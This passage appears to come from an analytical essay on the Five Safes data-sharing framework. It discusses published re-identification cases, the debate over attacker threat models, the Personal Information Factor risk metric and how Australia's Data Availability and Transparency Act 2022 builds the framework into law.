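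The department adopted the Five Safes only after releasing the data, to handle requests from approved researchers, according to the investigation report of the federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2018). The department had considered attackers, using a "motivated intruder" test that assumes a reasonably competent person with no specialist skills. It also thought it extremely unlikely that anyone with the expertise to decrypt the doctors' numbers would try. The Melbourne researchers decrypted them within six weeks, and people on Twitter had already been discussing the weakness.

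The test also left out attackers who already held part of the data. Health insurers know much of their customers' billing history. Culnane and colleagues found that nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014 had received a unique total in medical benefits that year. An insurer might therefore find a former customer's records and follow them through later years. The Medicare case shows that a threat model can fail because the custodian assumes too weak an attacker.

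The case also counts in favour of the Five Safes, because a custodian working through the five dimensions would have seen that open release removed the controls on people, projects and settings. The department had relied on an earlier review of pharmaceutical data that went to fewer than 20 approved clients, for purposes a committee had checked. The open file had about 1,500 downloads in a month. Suppose that one recipient in a thousand would try to identify somebody. The chance that at least one tries is then 2 per cent with 20 recipients and 78 per cent with 1,500.

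The OAIC found that the dataset identified doctors but that patients were not "reasonably identifiable", because the risk to any given patient was very low. It accepted that the researchers had probably identified a few patients. Its conclusion depends on which attacker one considers, because the risk is low for a patient chosen at random but much higher for someone in the sample whose life is well documented and whom an attacker has a reason to look for.

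**Melbourne transport cards.** Public Transport Victoria gave the competition records of 15.2 million cards and nearly 2 billion scans. In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019) describe how two of them found their own cards from two journey times each. They then found a colleague's card from one shared tram ride and a little background knowledge. They also identified a state politician, who later agreed to appear in the study, by matching 18 tweets about train travel to one card's records.

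To measure the problem across the whole system, they picked journeys at random from each card and checked whether any other card had the same ones. Over a year of data, the exact times of two journeys were enough to single out more than 90 per cent of cards. Even with times cut to the hour, four journeys with their stops singled out over 60 per cent of cards in a single week's data. Experts at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, examined the data separately and, according to OVIC, found that more than three in five pairs of scans were unique when they knew the times and stops.

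The transport agency had considered this attack and dismissed it. Its assessment said that an intruder would need detailed knowledge of someone's movements, "basically a travel diary". The agency had considered roughly the right kind of attacker but had not used its own data to check how much that attacker would need to know. OVIC later listed people with a motive, including an abuser looking for a spouse, a parent in a custody dispute and someone who suspects a partner of having an affair. Such people often already know a few of the target's journeys.

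The agency had not used the Five Safes, which had no formal status in Victoria. OVIC found that it had considered only safe data, and suggested that considering the other dimensions would have led it towards a fixed list of participants, a ban on re-identification and a secure system. This supports the framework, but OVIC added that the framework is not appropriate for open data unless the custodian can restrict later use. Green and Ritchie do apply it to open files, relying on the data alone for protection. Under their approach, the agency could have given its data the highest rating because it believed it had anonymised them, and then made the same release. The study therefore supports a narrower criticism, that the framework does not require anyone to test a custodian's belief that its data are safe.

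New South Wales had released similar transport records in 2016 with a clearer idea of what it was guarding against. It published only the number of scans at each place in each 15-minute period, and used differential privacy to add noise to the totals. It also hired the Melbourne researchers to examine the method before publication. Culnane and colleagues judged the protection sufficient, although they recommended stronger differential privacy for future releases. The drawback was that analysts could not follow a passenger from one trip to the next.

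To link records about the same person across datasets without showing analysts any names, the ONS replaced each name with a code made using a secret key. It also supplied a table of scores showing how similar the names behind the codes were, to allow for misspellings. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation*, reviewed the scheme from the ONS's published reports, without access to its data. They built a similar table from about 351,000 Australian surnames and found that over 56 per cent of the entries had a unique set of scores. Anyone with an ordinary list of surnames could therefore work out many of the names behind the codes.

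The ONS said the approach should resist "all currently-feasible attacks", partly because others might use it in less controlled settings. It also assumed that analysts inside the environment lacked the necessary software, although common statistical packages include it.

This is the only one of the three cases that resembles a full Five Safes arrangement, because the coded records sat in a research environment with physical, technical and procedural controls. Culnane and colleagues concluded that these controls still protected the data, and said this demonstrated the value of such environments. They had not tested the environment, so this was a judgement about its design. Even so, their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Culnane and Rubinstein's later comparison of the framework to a house of cards.

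### The case against imagining the worst

Statisticians often write the risk of identification as a product:

P(identification) = P(attempt) × P(identification | attempt).

Defenders of the framework mostly argue about the first factor, the chance that anyone will try, whereas the Melbourne researchers studied the second, the chance that someone who tries will succeed.

Green and Ritchie doubt that a custodian can put reliable numbers on either. They list eight choices that anyone modelling disclosure must make: the attack scenario, the attacker's motivation, what the attacker already knows, the attacker's time and resources, the other data available, the other statistics already published, what similar results will appear in future, and whether the attacker can try repeatedly. Software can then calculate a risk to many decimal places, but they say that none of these results has external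 validity, meaning that a figure based on one set of assumptions may not hold in the real world.

The estimated risk of re-identification depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. Suppose an attacker knows a woman's age group and district, and 50 records match. The attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of picking hers. If the attacker also knows her occupation, and only five of those records share it, the chance rises to 1 in 5. Adding the month she went into hospital may leave only one record. The data are the same in each case, and the custodian cannot tell which attacker to expect. *Functional Anonymisation and the Data Environment* makes the same point about outside information and notes that people may have published on social media the facts a custodian is trying to protect.

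Green and Ritchie add that modellers' "worst cases" are only the worst cases they can handle mathematically. No model gives the chance that a user will happen to recognise someone, or that an authorised user will sell market-sensitive information. They also worry that decision-makers trust a number more than a verbal description, regardless of the number's quality. They would use such models as supporting evidence, mainly to compare options.

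Hafner, Ritchie and Lenz, in *User-focused threat identification for anonymised microdata*, a 2015 working paper, propose starting from what users actually do. A later version, Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie, in *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata*, gives four reasons not to plan real releases around worst-case attackers:

- Guarding against an extreme attacker has a cost in lost research, and the law generally requires only reasonable protection.
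- There is no evidence that the usual worst cases ever happen. Analysts often test a protected file by matching it against the original survey, as if an intruder had a perfect copy, whereas real commercial databases match official records poorly.
- The modelled worst case is not the real one, which might be a leak of the original data onto the internet.
- The choice of a worst case is as subjective as any other choice.

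Hafner and colleagues tried their approach on a European survey of business innovation. The previous method had altered every value of every continuous variable, and researchers found the result too unreliable for serious work. Hafner and colleagues looked at how researchers used the survey and identified three credible threats, all of them mistakes by honest users. A researcher might publish a table with only one or two firms in a cell, or comment on a firm that dominated a cell or the whole dataset. Protecting against these mistakes meant altering under 1 per cent of the values of a single variable.

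As evidence about users, both versions cite ten years at one controlled facility, where staff recorded three deliberate acts of misuse and about ten mistakes. The later version compares these with some 6,000 visits, and the earlier one with some 10,000. In all three deliberate cases, the researchers acted for convenience, not to identify anyone. Both versions also report no known case, at any facility, of a licensed or supervised user attacking data in the way the standard scenarios assume.

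This record suggests that malicious users are rare, but it does not show that a custodian can ignore them. At the usual 95 per cent limit, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,000 visits even with no cases in 6,000. Many visits will have been repeat visits, and if 600 researchers made them all, the limit would be about 1 in 200 researchers. The calculation also assumes that staff would have noticed an attempt. In the worst incident that Hafner and colleagues describe, a group of researchers exploited a flaw in the controls to download a dataset piece by piece over several months. They wanted the data on their own desktops, but a malicious user could have exploited the same flaw.

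In 2026, someone offered licensed UK Biobank records for sale to buyers who had never agreed to a licence. A list of threats limited to researchers' mistakes would not have included this.

The innovation survey was also a favourable case, because company records are hard to match and news that a firm launched a product a few years ago is worth little to anyone else. With travel or medical histories, an acquaintance may know a few exact dates and care a great deal about the rest of the record. Germany treats data as anonymous if identifying someone would cost more than the information is worth. That rule is sensible for commercial attackers, but an abusive former partner may put a very high value on a record that has no market price.

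Hafner and colleagues concede that open files may face a real intruder, since one malicious person anywhere in the world could be enough. They answer that no law requires protection against every possible attacker for all time. For licensed and supervised data, they argue that fear of intruders is a reason to improve accreditation, because it is easier to check that a researcher has a relevant degree and a university job than to guess which databases an intruder might match with the data. But those credentials are weak evidence of what the researcher will want next year, and no evidence of who else may get into the researcher's computer.

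### Naming an uncertain attacker

Even when uncertainty about attackers is a good reason to distrust a precise probability, a custodian should still name possible attackers, because it makes assumptions about them whether or not it writes those assumptions down. If it restores detailed geography to a file because only trained researchers will see the file, it has assumed that none of them will look up a neighbour. Green and Ritchie's eight choices would work well as the headings of a threat model, and a custodian could fill them in with words rather than probabilities.

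Hafner and colleagues have written a threat model that assumes a careless researcher rather than a malicious intruder. They report that the previous protection strategy for the innovation survey ruled out deliberate misuse and named no other threat, yet treated every record as a potential problem. Once they had named three threats, they could leave almost all the data unchanged. Their work is a strong argument against always assuming the worst attacker, and shows that a vague fear of disclosure can leave researchers with less useful data than a specific one.

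A custodian can name an attacker and still accept some of the risk. For the remote hospital records, it might deter curious users with audits, require secure devices to keep outsiders away, and accept that a determined insider could memorise a few facts. Accepting that last risk may be reasonable if the research is valuable, and writing the decision down lets a regulator or a patient group disagree with it.

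An agency can still name the wrong attackers, as the Department of Health, Public Transport Victoria and the ONS all found. But other people can test a written assumption. The Melbourne researchers found the flaws through the descriptions of methods that the Department of Health and the ONS had published. Public Transport Victoria's remark about a travel diary was in an internal form, and the public learned of it from the regulator's report, more than a year after the data went online.

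## The absence of a measurable standard

Testing a written assumption can show a custodian that its data are easier to re-identify than it had thought, but whether the remaining risk is too high depends on how much risk the custodian will accept. The Five Safes framework sets no limit on risk, either for a single dimension or for all five together, so each custodian has to set its own. Culnane and colleagues point out that some custodians have no experience of this work and others are under pressure to share.

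### Compliance without a test

Green and Ritchie invented a plan in which a manager relies on trusted friends and skips ethics review. The plan is obviously bad, but it breaks no condition of the framework because the manager has an answer under every heading. An auditor could call these answers poor only by drawing on knowledge of ethics and disclosure control from outside the framework.

The government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant" raises the same problem. If an organisation says that every cell in its published tables contains at least ten people, an outsider can disprove this by finding one smaller cell. No such test exists for Five Safes compliance, so the manager in the mock plan could claim it as easily as a careful statistical office could. Green and Ritchie suppose that the phrase "reassures a decision-maker somewhere", which is worrying because the claim can't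 be tested.

Brennan and colleagues called the framework a "box ticking exercise" in a 2019 submission to a Western Australian consultation. Green and Ritchie concede that it can be, but object that the submission treats the framework as both inflexible and indeterminate. Those two criticisms are compatible, since an organisation may have to address all five dimensions and still be free to write anything about them.

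Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework gives custodians no reason to prefer strong technical measures, such as cryptography or differential privacy, to weak ones, such as *k*-anonymity. A custodian can list either differential privacy or *k*-anonymity under "safe data". Under *k*-anonymity, if all *k* records matching a person show the same diagnosis, an intruder learns that person's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs.

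A ranking of technical measures would help a custodian choose between two ways of publishing the same totals, but it would not help with people, projects or settings. Bailie and Gong note that even for data and outputs, differential privacy does not account for how sensitive the records are, so a file about patients with a stigmatised disease and a log of coffee-shop customers' dairy preferences can meet the same standard.

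Differential privacy still requires someone to choose a limit, ε. When ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 1.1. When ε is 10, the maximum is about 22,000, so the guarantee is close to worthless even though the release is still differentially private. However, once a custodian has chosen and published ε, its method either satisfies the limit or fails it, and an outsider can object to the choice. The Five Safes framework does not require a comparable limit for any of its dimensions.

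### What "safe" measures

Green and Ritchie say that in the early 2010s organisations began to read the framework as requiring every dimension to be safe in the ordinary sense. *Using the Five Safes* warns that the name "can be misleading" for this reason. Green and Ritchie accuse Culnane and colleagues of attacking a straw man, meaning that the critics made the same mistake.

The straw-man reply is only partly fair. Culnane and colleagues do say that absolute safety is pointless, because a custodian could achieve it only by refusing all users or deleting all the data. But they conclude that any real arrangement must be "a point on a scale of safety", which is also how the defenders understand it. The reply does not address their further objection that, even if such a scale existed, different organisations could not realistically apply it in a consistent and measurable way.

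The Five Safes scales provide, at best, a rough order, not a measurement that different people could take and get the same result. Most people would agree that a locked room is a stronger setting than a researcher's laptop, but careful authors have given opposite ratings to the data in an open file. McEachern (2021), who supports the framework, reports "wide variation in the understanding and interpretation of each dimension" in *CADRE Five Safes Framework*. If two custodians mean different things by "high" control, neither learns much from the other's rating.

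The criticism therefore still applies when "safe" is a matter of degree. Anyone who calls safety a measure should be able to state its units and how much is enough, but the framework omits both by design.

The word "safe" matters less than the lack of a measurable standard, although it may do some harm. Culnane and colleagues argue that calling an activity "safe" makes it seem more approachable than calling it "low risk". They offer no evidence for this, but it is plausible. Green and Ritchie find that "dimensions of control" means more to data holders and the public. That name would make it harder to mistake a rating for a guarantee, but custodians would still have to decide how much control was enough.

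### The case for judgement

Green and Ritchie regard the lack of numbers as "an essential strength of the model", partly because controls depend on one another and there is uncertainty about attackers. They also argue that no dimension has a meaningful metric, let alone one that all five share.

To score a project, for instance, a custodian might compare the lives that a linked dataset could save with the cost of a possible breach. Green and Ritchie say that most of these costs and benefits are unknowable. Analysts often ask instead which design delivers a project most cheaply, but this assumes that the project is worth its risks.

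The chance of re-identification seems a natural common measure. Green and Ritchie reject it because a custodian can almost always reduce that chance by spending more, so the chance alone is not enough to base a decision on. This shows that the custodian needs to know the cost as well as the risk, but not that the risk is the wrong thing to measure. Governments, for example, count road deaths even though they can reduce them by spending more.

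Their other argument concerns a "Hawthorne effect", in which people change their behaviour in response to the system around them. Custodians design training and computer systems to change what users do, and how they introduce the rules affects how users respond. Institutions also develop cultures that resist later changes. A score calculated before the system opens may therefore be wrong once people start using it. This is a good argument against relying on a single early estimate and for measuring again later, for example by counting how often staff reject outputs or find users breaking rules.

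Green and Ritchie worry that people trust numbers too readily. They cite the public debate about the reproduction rate of COVID-19, which centred on whether the figure was above or below one. Hardly anyone outside science discussed its confidence interval or the bias in the samples. A minister who hears that a release has a 0.3 per cent disclosure risk may likewise not ask how reliable that estimate is.

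These arguments are strongest against a single score for a whole arrangement. They do not justify having no standard, because a standard need not be a number. For example, "No one may see individual records before completing training" is a minimum condition that a custodian can plainly fail, and applying it requires no estimate of probability. Green and Ritchie say that subjective decisions, "properly implemented", are consistent and transparent, but without some agreed conditions it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a custodian had implemented them properly.

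### The Personal Information Factor

In a submission to the statutory review of the DAT Act, by contrast, the Australian Computer Society (2025), a professional body for technology workers, called the Five Safes "inherently qualitative" and the lack of quantification "a critical flaw". It wanted everyone sharing data under the Act to record a number, such as its own Personal Information Factor (PIF), for the re-identification risk that remains after controls.

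The Australian Computer Society's *Sharing data in trusted frameworks* (2021) explains how the PIF works. The calculation starts with a table that has one row per person and one column per fact. It assumes an attacker who knows that someone is in the table but does not know any of the facts, and asks how much the attacker would learn from that person's row. The unit is the bit. If a fraction *p* of people share a value, then learning that someone has it gives

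information gained = log₂(1/*p*).

One of four equally common values is worth 2 bits, and a value that only 1 person in 64 has is worth 6. The analyst adds up the bits across each row, divides the total by the number of identical rows, and takes the highest result in the table:

PIF = largest value of (information in a row ÷ number of identical rows).

Suppose a table of infections gives each person's age group (eight equally common values, 3 bits), district (sixteen, 4 bits) and source of infection (four, 2 bits). Every row contains 9 bits, so if even one row is unique, the PIF is 9. If the custodian deletes the district, each row contains 5 bits. If at least five people then share each combination of age group and source, the PIF is at most 1.

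The New South Wales government used the PIF in 2020, when it began publishing daily COVID-19 cases by postcode. Officials calculated the PIF for all the fields they might release, then split the data into smaller tables. One gave date and location, another date and age group, and another date and likely source of infection. The later tables started from a later date so that nobody could join them back together. Officials checked each day that the PIF was down to an agreed level before they published.

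In this case a release could fail a test, but the PIF did not determine where the level should be set. Officials set it by discussing sensitivity, re-identification, and the difference between data released in the public interest and data that were merely "of interest to the public".

The Australian Computer Society acknowledges that the PIF is not an absolute measure of identifiability. No fixed number of bits makes a person identifiable, because the number needed depends on what an attacker already knows. New South Wales has about 8 million people, so 23 bits are enough to give each of them a different code (log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 22.9). If 8,000 of them share a certain man's height, learning it gives an attacker about 10 bits but leaves 8,000 candidates. If the attacker already knows that he is one of 500 patients at a clinic, however, about 9 bits of the right information could single him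 out.

The Society therefore found the PIF useful mainly for comparisons. A custodian can calculate the PIF for a dataset it has long considered safe to share in a certain environment, then hold new datasets to the same level. Green and Ritchie also accept numerical models as evidence of relative risk, so the two sides are closer on this point than they sound. They still disagree about whether the law should require a number.

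The formula has other weaknesses that matter if a custodian relies on it as a pass mark:

- **Unusual combinations.** The Society calls the total for a row an upper bound, because some facts can be inferred from others. That is true on average but not for every row. If half of people are men and 1 in 64 people is a midwife, the formula gives a male midwife 1 + 6 = 7 bits. If only 1 person in 1,024 is a male midwife, the correct figure is 10. The formula can therefore understate the risk for people whose combination of traits is rare.
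- **Identical rows.** If two identical rows both record a psychiatric admission, the PIF for those rows is half what it would be for one. An attacker who knows that a neighbour is in one of the two rows still learns about the admission.
- **Sensitivity.** A fact that is true of half the people in a table is worth 1 bit whether it concerns their coffee or their criminal record. The Society assesses sensitivity separately.

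A high PIF is thus a useful warning, but a release with a low PIF may still be unsafe. Recording the PIF would at least give a regulator a figure to check and compare across releases. It does not measure the honesty of the users or the value of the project.

### Rules, principles and accreditation

Custodians can also make the framework more exact by writing rules. Green and Ritchie contrast a rule with a principle for each dimension:

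| Dimension | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | List the valid uses | Specify which benefits applicants must demonstrate and which risks they must consider |
| People | Require a specific accreditation, such as meeting civil service appointment criteria | Require "appropriate" training |
| Settings | Follow the government IT standard | Follow the practices in ISO 27001, an international security standard: choose a system and be able to demonstrate its integrity |
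| Outputs | Apply a minimum cell count to tables | Use the minimum as a rule of thumb, but allow appeals for important results that are demonstrably safe to publish |
| Data | Draw a clear boundary between anonymised and other data | Require data that are "appropriate" to the environment |

Rules work well when everyone understands the terms, but badly when the meaning of those terms depends on context. As an example of a rule that works well, Green and Ritchie cite the UK Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it a crime to try to re-identify people in de-identified data, with a few specific exceptions. But no statute unambiguously defines "anonymous", because a file that is anonymous in a locked facility may not be anonymous on the internet.

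Principles avoid this problem but have little force by themselves. Nobody can fail a requirement for "appropriate" training until someone with authority decides which training counts. Under accreditation, a regulator makes that decision in advance and can reject an applicant. Green and Ritchie compare this to financial markets, where good conduct is hard to define and many regulators accredit practitioners instead.

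Accreditation is a good answer to the complaint that organisations can declare themselves compliant, provided the accrediting body is independent of the custodian. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about missing standards, because the regulator must still decide what "appropriate" means. A single regulator handling many applications is more likely to be consistent than dozens of custodians working alone, but outsiders can check this only if the regulator publishes its criteria and reasons. Green and Ritchie themselves warn that principles may seem unclear and lead to uneven treatment, and they call transparency essential.

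The principle for outputs suggests a useful compromise. If the minimum is ten firms per cell, a strict rule would block a table with eight firms in one cell, even if the figure were harmless. Under the principle, the researcher could argue for an exception. The custodian still has a definite number for ordinary cases, and anyone reviewing its decisions can check how often and why it made exceptions. Custodians could do the same in other dimensions, for example by requiring a named training course unless a user can show equivalent experience.

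### Checklists and additional safes

Other attempts to make the framework more precise have focused on its headings and paperwork. CADRE, an Australian project to build shared infrastructure for requesting sensitive data, developed a checklist because the framework did not require a quantitative evaluation of risk. Its platform is meant to standardise the documents in a request, help custodians make decisions, and let institutions share information about researchers and their accreditation. McEachern, who edited the design, also added "organisations" and "groups" to the five concepts.

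Standard forms make decisions easier to compare. If two custodians receive the same application and only one approves it, somebody can ask why. But the forms do not make custodians agree, and a checklist can encourage the habit that Brennan and colleagues complained about. The Digital Health CRC's *Safety Assessment (Five Safes)*, an Australian online form for releasing synthetic health data (artificial records that imitate real ones), has a counter that starts at "0 / 10" and tracks the required items completed. A form can be complete even if the release is a bad idea. The form's advice to link to policies, agreements and monitoring dashboards is more useful, because a reviewer can open the links and check that each control exists.

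The Australian Computer Society went further and attached to its submission a framework that matches types of data to levels of control. Data that could reasonably identify people need a "very high" control environment, with expert users and explicit authority for the work. Data on sensitive subjects that could not reasonably identify anyone may go into a "high" one. This framework is much closer to a set of minimum conditions than the original five headings are. Its levels still depend on distinguishing "expert" analysts from "very skilled" ones, although the Society says the assessment should be objective and repeatable.

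Several groups would rather add dimensions to the framework. Besides "safe lifecycle", the Society has proposed "safe organisations" (whether the organisation follows agreed procedures), "safe outcomes" and "safe use" (what happens when people act on the results), and "safe response" (what happens after an accident). The UK Health Data Research Alliance proposed "safe return", which would let a hospital re-identify patients when an analysis finds something relevant to their care.

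Some of these proposals identify real gaps. The Australian Computer Society imagines a council that maps the water temperature of a lake with sensors, some of them near isolated homes, where the readings might reveal when people are at home. The council can combine readings before publishing the map, but the Society says the five headings do not specify who is responsible if someone misuses or misunderstands the map, or for whom the arrangement is supposed to be safe.

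Green and Ritchie reply that the existing dimensions can cover these questions. They argue that more headings would blur the boundaries between dimensions and encourage turf wars, and that many of the additions concern whether an organisation does its job competently, which no heading can guarantee. They are probably right about the number of headings, because projects, outputs, outcomes and use already overlap. Still, as they partly concede, a separate heading for accidents might make an organisation plan for one. But a custodian can answer a sixth or seventh question as badly as the first five, because new headings give it more to consider without setting a standard for which answers are unacceptable.

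### From projects to programmes

The UK Office for Statistics Regulation recommended a review of the framework in July 2023 because technology had changed and data linkage had become more complex. In a later blog post, Ed Humpherson, its Director General for Regulation, tentatively suggested replacing "safe projects" with "safe programmes", so that approval would cover a broad area of research. For example, a researcher studying wealth and health may not know in advance which variables will matter, and has to apply again under project approval if the approved ones turn out to be wrong.

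A broader approval would make the test of purpose less exact, whereas the critics want it to be more exact. But Ritchie told Humpherson that the present system encourages researchers to ask for as much data as possible in their first application, because they fear the delay of a second. A precise rule about variables may therefore give researchers more detail than they need. A broader approval would remove that incentive, but it would also make it easier for a dishonest user to depart from the stated purpose without breaking the terms.

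Another expert whom Humpherson consulted suggested that data owners could publish "hard-line restrictions" stating which programmes they would never approve. This safeguard would suit broader approvals. Applicants would know the limits in advance, and outsiders could see when an owner had ignored them. The leaders of the ONS's Integrated Data Service, by contrast, told Humpherson that the Five Safes should not be treated as separate minimum standards, and repeated the comparison with a graphic equaliser. A custodian could follow both pieces of advice by publishing a few conditions that it will never waive and balancing its other controls case by case.

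## How Australia wrote the framework into the Data Availability and Transparency Act

Australia's federal parliament adopted a version of this arrangement in 2022. Under the DAT Act, a custodian balances its controls using a test taken from the Five Safes, but it must also meet conditions it cannot waive. Parliament added many of those conditions late, after critics attacked a draft that relied much more heavily on the balancing test.

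### From an economic inquiry to an Act

In March 2016 the Treasurer, Scott Morrison, asked the Productivity Commission how Australia could make better use of public and private data. The Commission reported a year later that legal and cultural hurdles were "choking the use and value of Australia's data". It estimated that opening up public-sector data could bring gains of up to A$64 billion a year, according to *Data Sharing in the Australian Public Sector after the Optus and Medibank Incidents* (Hildenbrand, 2025). The Commission thought the agreements that agencies negotiated with one another were slow and needlessly complicated, and recommended relying on principles based on the Five Safes. Hildenbrand, who manages data sharing at Victoria's transport department, writes that the Commission seems to have chosen the framework because the ABS already used it and because of a paper Ritchie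 had co-written. Hildenbrand found no sign of an independent evaluation.

Hildenbrand notes that Ritchie has increasingly promoted the framework for sharing public-sector data. But in a 2020 working paper, Ritchie and Green called Australia's adoption of it "a substantial leap beyond current practices in other countries" and "more of a risk than a piecemeal approach".

According to Markham's *Data Availability and Transparency Bill 2020*, a briefing for members of parliament, the government appointed an interim National Data Commissioner in 2018 and consulted on an issues paper that year and a discussion paper the next. In 2019 it published a guide to five data sharing principles, so officials had the framework before any federal statute required it. The government released an exposure draft of the bill on 14 September 2020, closed comments on 6 November, and introduced the bill on 9 December,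 less than five weeks later.

A Senate committee reported on the bill on 29 April 2021. It asked for assurances about national security and clearer guidance on privacy but, unusually, made no recommendation on whether the Senate should pass the bill. The committee's Labor members called the bill "deeply flawed". Parliament passed an amended version in 2022, which received assent on 31 March and came into force the next day. The government's formal reply to the committee is dated March 2023, nearly a year later (Australian Government, 2023).

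### Fixed conditions around a balancing test

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2022) gives the text as parliament passed it. Section 13 authorises a federal body to share data only if a series of conditions all hold. The main ones are:

- The recipient is an accredited user. Only federal, state and territory bodies and Australian universities can become one.
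- The project serves at least one of three purposes: delivering government services, informing government policy and programs, or research and development. Law enforcement and national security are "precluded purposes".
- Section 17 does not bar the sharing. Among other things, it bars sharing data that came from intelligence agencies or that a court holds as evidence, and sharing that would breach a contract.
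- The project complies with the privacy protections in sections 16A to 16F.
- A registered data sharing agreement covers the project.
- The custodian is satisfied that the project is consistent with the five data sharing principles.

The first five are minimum conditions, and an official who recklessly shares data without authority risks five years in prison.

Permitted and prohibited purposes can be hard to tell apart. An agency may use shared data to decide whether someone is eligible for a payment, but not to check whether a past payment was correct, because that counts as enforcement. Australians had reason to care about this distinction after "Robodebt", an unlawful government scheme that matched welfare records with tax records to claim debts from people who had received benefits.

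The sixth condition is the one that allows offsetting. Section 16 restates the Five Safes as follows:

| Principle | Main requirement | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Project | An appropriate project or program of work | A reasonable expectation of serving the public interest; ethics processes "as appropriate in the circumstances" |
| People | Access only for appropriate persons | Suitable qualifications, affiliations or expertise; the recipient's experience, security and past breaches |
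| Setting | An appropriately controlled environment | Controls that suit the type and sensitivity of the data; reasonable security standards |
| Data | Appropriate protections | Only the data reasonably necessary for the purpose |
| Output | Only the agreed final output and whatever is needed to produce it | Thought about how people will use the output; only necessary data in the final version |

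The section uses "appropriate" or "appropriately" eight times and contains no measure of risk. The binding *Data Availability and Transparency Code 2022* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022) adds detail. According to Hildenbrand's summary, it requires custodians to assess the public interest and the ethics of a project, deal with conflicts of interest, and consider whether security standards are reasonable and proportionate. Officials who are unsure what security is appropriate would still have to judge what is proportionate.

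Section 16(11) requires a body to be satisfied that it has applied each principle so that, "when viewed as a whole", the risks are appropriately mitigated. This gives legal force to the joint assessment that Desai and colleagues recommended. A custodian must apply all five principles, but it may apply one lightly if the others reduce the risk enough. It does not have to name an attacker or state how much risk remains.

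The accredited user and any intermediary must separately reach the same conclusion as the custodian, so any of the three can stop a bad project. This is weaker than an outside check, because all three are taking part in the project and at least one of them badly wants the data.

Section 23 allows authorised sharing to go ahead despite any other federal, state or territory law. However, section 25 lets the custodian refuse a request for any reason, as long as it gives written reasons within 28 days of deciding. The Act therefore removes legal obstacles to sharing but puts almost no pressure on custodians to share.

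### One request through the scheme

Suppose a university team wants to know whether help with rent reduces antidepressant use. One federal department holds the payment records and another holds the prescription records.

The university first needs accreditation from the National Data Commissioner, who regulates the scheme. It then sends each department a written request. Each must consider the request within a reasonable time, but either can end the project by refusing. While the bill was before parliament, Universities Australia, which represents the sector, complained that nobody could review such a refusal on its merits.

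If both departments are willing, they check the fixed conditions. The project counts as research, and we can assume that section 17 does not bar the use of either dataset. The harder problem is that someone has to match the two sets of records, probably by name and date of birth, so the departments must share personal information. Section 16B lets them do this for research if each person consents. Without consent, they have to conclude that:

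- the project cannot proceed without the personal information
- the public interest in the project justifies sharing it without consent
- they are sharing only the minimum necessary
- one of several permitted circumstances exists

One permitted circumstance is that seeking consent would be unreasonable or impracticable, but having to ask a very large number of people is not enough on its own. Another is that the records go to an accredited data service provider, an expert intermediary that links them and passes on a version without personal information. The departments choose this second route, though the Act usually requires an accredited provider for linking detailed personal records from two agencies anyway.

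The departments, the university and the provider now apply the five principles. The researchers have asked for each patient's suburb and the week of each prescription. That is a lot of detail, but the provider will keep the linked file on its own system, block downloads and check every table. Section 16(11) allows the departments to accept the detail because of those controls. The departments do not have to consider whether a dishonest researcher with a phone camera could get round several of them at once.

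The parties then write a data sharing agreement. In it, they must describe the public interest, the final output and the steps they will take to apply each principle. They must also name any law that the sharing would break if section 23 did not override it. The agreement takes effect only once it is on the Commissioner's register, and the public can see some of its details.

The team can then do its analysis. It may publish its tables if the agreement allows this and the departments are satisfied that the release is authorised. If the payments department later asked the team to help find people it had overpaid, the team would have to refuse, because recovering overpayments is a precluded purpose.

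### Process without a technical barrier

The bill that critics read in 2020 and early 2021 had fewer fixed conditions, and companies could apply to become accredited users. Culnane and Rubinstein objected that the data sharing principles were a "process-based" protection with no technical barrier to misuse, so someone who had gone through the process could still misuse the data. They added that the bill's enforcement measures were aimed at obvious breaches, such as posting a whole dataset online, although other breaches might leave no trace. They accepted that such protection might be good enough for recipients who have no motive to cheat, perhaps because they depend on getting more data in future, but said that a scheme that relied on this had "a weak threat model".

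The Act as passed covers Culnane and Rubinstein's example of an organisation that deletes the shared data but keeps an advertising model built from it. It defines "output" to include any data that results from using the shared data, and "data" as any information that someone can communicate, analyse or process. A trained model fits these definitions, so using it for an unapproved purpose would be an offence even after the organisation had deleted the original records. But Culnane and Rubinstein were mainly worried about detection, and a wider definition does not help a regulator find out that the model exists.

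They go too far if they mean the scheme can never provide a technical barrier. In the rent study, the provider's system prevented downloads, and a custodian can require such a system under the setting principle. The problem is that the custodian can also decide not to if it thinks the other principles reduce the risk enough.

Culnane and Rubinstein also found a gap in the ban on using shared data for enforcement. The exposure draft allowed projects on matters that related "generally" to compliance with the law. An agency could therefore use real people's records to model which regions had high levels of non-compliance, then target investigations there. Under the stricter final Act, a project may relate to enforcement only in a general way, and it must not involve anyone in detecting, investigating or punishing breaches. The user must also agree not to use the output for a precluded purpose.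 Investigators could still get some outputs, because a copy leaves the scheme when someone outside it obtains it through an authorised release. If the researchers lawfully published a map of non-compliance, for example, investigators could read it.

### The wrong test for disclosure

Salinger Privacy, an Australian consultancy, thought the bill used the Five Safes for something it was not designed to do. Statistical offices use the framework to manage the risk that someone will re-identify people in a de-identified dataset. The bill made it the main test of whether an agency should disclose information at all, including information with names attached.

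This is a good objection, because much of the framework is of little use when the data already identifies people. If one agency sends another a person's address so that it can fill in a form, nobody needs to re-identify the record. The person might still object to the sharing, however secure it is. Defenders could answer that the projects dimension covers purpose, law and ethics, but the Act turns it into a test of whether an "appropriate project" can reasonably be expected to serve the public interest, and an agency could say that of most things it wants to do.

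Salinger Privacy also pointed out that the draft required neither de-identification nor independent ethics review. It feared that a company could "buy a ticket into the data club" and profit from records people had been obliged to give the government. Its principal, Anna Johnston, was one of 14 privacy experts who later made a submission to the Senate committee. Hildenbrand quotes their view that the framework was "even less fit as a replacement for current legal and ethical criteria" than it was for de-identification.

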